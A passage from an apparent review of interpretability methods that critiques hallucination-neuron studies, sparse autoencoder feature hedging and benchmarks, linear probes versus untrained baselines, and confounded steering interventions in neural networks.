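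|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Two sets of eight neurons that share five have an overlap of 0.45. The selections therefore weren't arbitrary, but a different sample of questions would have produced a noticeably different list. The trivia and biomedical searches shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but no neuron appeared in all three lists. So a handful of neurons can predict hallucination in this model, but hallucination isn't located only in these neurons.

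Cavus and colleagues also report a small causal effect. Silencing the trivia neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. They say that silencing random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce this drop, but accuracy in that control was 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may have nothing to do with the selected neurons. A drop is also odd, since silencing neurons that cause hallucination should make answers more accurate. Some of the selected neurons may instead signal a correct answer.

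None of these checks addresses confounds in the questions. The questions a model always answers correctly are probably about better-known subjects than the questions it never answers correctly, so the neurons may respond to how familiar the subject is.

### Features learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is called a latent, and researchers work out what it represents from the texts that activate it. The training uses no labels, so a researcher can't introduce a confound by choosing labelled examples badly, but concepts still occur together in the training text.

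*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows how this correlation affects an autoencoder's latents when there are fewer latents than concepts. To put one of its cases in terms of emails, suppose 60% are rude and short, 30% are polite and short, and 10% are polite and long. Rude, short emails have a hidden state of zero, being polite adds one unit in one direction, and being long adds one unit in a perpendicular direction. The autoencoder has only one latent.

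If the latent's direction is pure politeness, the reconstruction omits only the length of the long emails, so the mean squared error is 0.10. The best direction contains 0.96 units of politeness and 0.29 units of length and reduces the error to 0.07. The latent's activity is then proportional to T + 0.3N, a mixed score like the one in the proof about accuracy, although nobody supplied any labels.

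Chanin and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on the latents' activity helped with this problem when the concepts were merely correlated, but didn't solve it when one concept occurred only with the other. When the autoencoder had a latent for each concept, it recovered correlated concepts correctly but made a different error with concepts in a hierarchy. For example, a latent for American cities might stay inactive for Detroit because Detroit has its own latent.

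Language models almost certainly represent more concepts than any autoencoder has latents. To measure mixing in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old latents moved along the new ones' directions. The effect was much weaker in larger autoencoders but was still present at 65,536 latents.

Autoencoders also show little advantage over probes in tests with known concepts. In the sentences that Mueller and colleagues generated, probes identified concepts better than autoencoders until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. One kind of autoencoder kept a steady score even when two concepts always occurred together. It learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, which gives it some of the information that matched stimuli provide.

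Good reconstruction of hidden states is weak evidence that an autoencoder has separated concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial hidden states from 16,384 known features, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. No type of autoencoder they tested recovered the features perfectly, and the type that recovered them best reconstructed the hidden states poorly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, on simpler synthetic data, three of four types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

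One standard benchmark score, spurious correlation removal, is meant to measure this separation directly. Researchers train a deliberately biased probe, for example on data in which every doctor is a man, then switch off the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that with 500 latents switched off, the score worsened as the autoencoders trained. On artificial data, the score was negatively correlated with the autoencoders' true quality when many latents were switched off. Chanin recommends abandoning the score.

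A latent that reliably separates two kinds of text may still be responding to a superficial cue. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues that a latent can distinguish reasoning from other text by detecting a few characteristic words. It recommends paraphrasing the texts that activate the latent most. This changes the wording but not the reasoning, so a true reasoning feature should stay active.

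### Linear probes and linear representations

Even a probe that detects exactly the intended property may reveal little about how the network organises its hidden states. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out that a weighted sum of enough random curved functions can approximate almost any smooth property of the input. A linear probe calculates such a sum, so it can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. A crossed design doesn't rule this out, because the probe does detect the right property.

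Kutluozen and colleagues demonstrated this with networks whose input depended on two coordinates. Once an untrained network had about 100 features, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly, as it did from a trained one. They therefore also predicted the features from the coordinates. At a width of 1,024, the coordinates explained about 20% of the variance in the features before training, 78% after ordinary training, and 99% after training with a penalty on large weights.

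They then applied both tests to DINOv3, a vision network, using drawings with 12 known position coordinates. A linear probe reached an average R² of 0.88 on DINOv3 and 0.33 on an untrained copy, though better tuning of the probe raised the untrained copy's score to 0.66. In the reverse direction, the coordinates explained 18% of the variance in DINOv3 and 2% in the untrained copy. Because 12 coordinates can explain only a limited share of the variance in a 768-dimensional space, they also compared the results with the possible maximum. In one of the two drawing styles, DINOv3 reached 35% of that maximum and the untrained copy 5%.

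Two further tests checked whether the coordinates matched the directions in which the hidden states varied most, and whether a probe trained on one drawing style worked on the other. DINOv3 did better than the untrained copy on both. When the style changed, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the copy. Training had clearly added structure, but the positions were far from the main content of the hidden states.

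Whether a low reverse score counts against a linear representation depends on the definition. Suppose a hidden state has 100 uncorrelated entries with equal variance, and one of them is exactly politeness. A linear probe for politeness will have an R² of 1, but politeness will explain only 1% of the variance in the hidden state. Most researchers would still call this a linear representation. Kutluozen and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which the property must account for most of the variance, and they accept that a low reverse score rules out a linear representation only in this stricter sense. Their argument still shows that researchers need to compare a probe's accuracy with that of a probe on an untrained network before crediting it to learning.

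### Decodable, but does the network use it?

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) used concept removal to test which properties matter to small networks trained on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To choose the right closing bracket, a network must identify the most recent bracket that is still open. Researchers can also calculate the depth (how many brackets are open) and the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure.

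Linear probes could predict both depth and distance from the hidden states. In the harder versions of the task, predicted and true depth had a correlation of 0.67, yet removing the depth directions didn't reduce the network's accuracy, and removing a few distance directions had almost no effect. The networks also had an attention link, a route for information between tokens, from each closing bracket to its partner. Blocking this link lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

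This is strong evidence that the attention link is necessary, but weaker evidence that the network doesn't use depth or distance. Further tests showed that the depth and distance directions help determine where the link points. A property can matter at one step and be redundant at another, so removing it in one place doesn't show that the network never uses it. The comparison is also uneven, because Sharma and colleagues tested depth and distance by removing directions, but tested the link by blocking it. Their networks had only two layers, and a single bracket determined the correct answer.

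In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether models whose hidden states reveal more syntax also behave more grammatically. They trained three kinds of syntax probe, including the structural probe, on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour by counting how often each model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point.

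None of the three probes significantly predicted overall behaviour. Across 13 grammatical phenomena, the only significant result was for agreement between words such as "himself" and the noun they refer to, and only for two of the probes. A control probe trained to recover similarities in word meaning also correlated strongly with performance on one grammatical task, so Agarwal and colleagues reasonably distrust the agreement result. On some of the hardest sentences, they also checked whether the structural probe found the crucial link, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success matched the model's in only 40–60% of cases.

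The results rule out a strong relation between probing and behaviour but not a moderate one. For the structural probe, the reported fit implies a correlation of about 0.28 across 32 models, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.08 to 0.57. The probe itself could also explain a weak relation, since structural probes are sensitive to the distance between words. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using syntax probes to predict behaviour than for the claim that models make grammatical choices without syntax.

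### What an intervention changes

Intervening on a direction learned from confounded data may not show which property affects a network's behavior. If politeness and length are correlated in the data, changing the politeness direction may also change length. Many researchers use interventions to settle questions that a probe's accuracy can't, and they conclude that politeness caused any resulting change in behavior, but length could have caused it.

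*ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an example from Erogullari and colleagues using celebrity photographs. Beards and neckties occurred almost only in pictures of men, and their concept vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. Steering an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair. If a classifier had then changed its answer, nobody could have attributed the change to the necktie alone.

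Kumar and colleagues showed that concept removal causes similar problems. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that more powerful interventions may change the target property more completely but also do more damage to other properties. A large effect on behaviour could therefore come from the intended change or from the collateral damage.

Mueller and colleagues measured this damage for autoencoder latents. They chose the latent most correlated with each concept, raised its activity to five times its usual maximum, and used probes at the final layer to see which concepts changed. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the total change in the others. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the autoencoders they report, so the unintended changes generally added up to more than the intended one. That total covers seven to nine other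 values, such as "past tense" or "news", so each side effect may still have been small.

Correlated training data can't be the main cause of these side effects, because they looked much the same whether two concepts in the autoencoder's training data had a correlation of 0.1 or 0.9. Steering far beyond the usual range may have contributed. The effect of steering two latents together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so even latents that don't interact can each change several concepts.

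*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes reporting two scores for every intervention. Completeness (C) measures how fully it changed the target property, and selectivity (S) here measures how well it left other properties alone. Overall reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is 0. One with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.45.

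These scores depend on accurate measurements of what changed, and a probe used to measure side effects can be confounded too. Mueller and colleagues checked that each probe was at chance on the other concepts. But when politeness and length are unrelated, a classifier based on T + 0.3N can pass that check despite using length, because every polite email still scores above every rude one. Where possible, researchers should measure side effects directly in the output, for example by counting the words in each email.

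Comparing a steering direction with random directions, as in the steering test for reasoning types, controls for general disturbance but not for a correlated property. Most random directions will hardly change an email's length, so a politeness direction that also makes emails longer could beat all of them just because of the added length. A stricter control would steer along a length direction until the emails grew by the same number of words. If readers' approval rose just as much, the original experiment would provide no evidence that politeness mattered.
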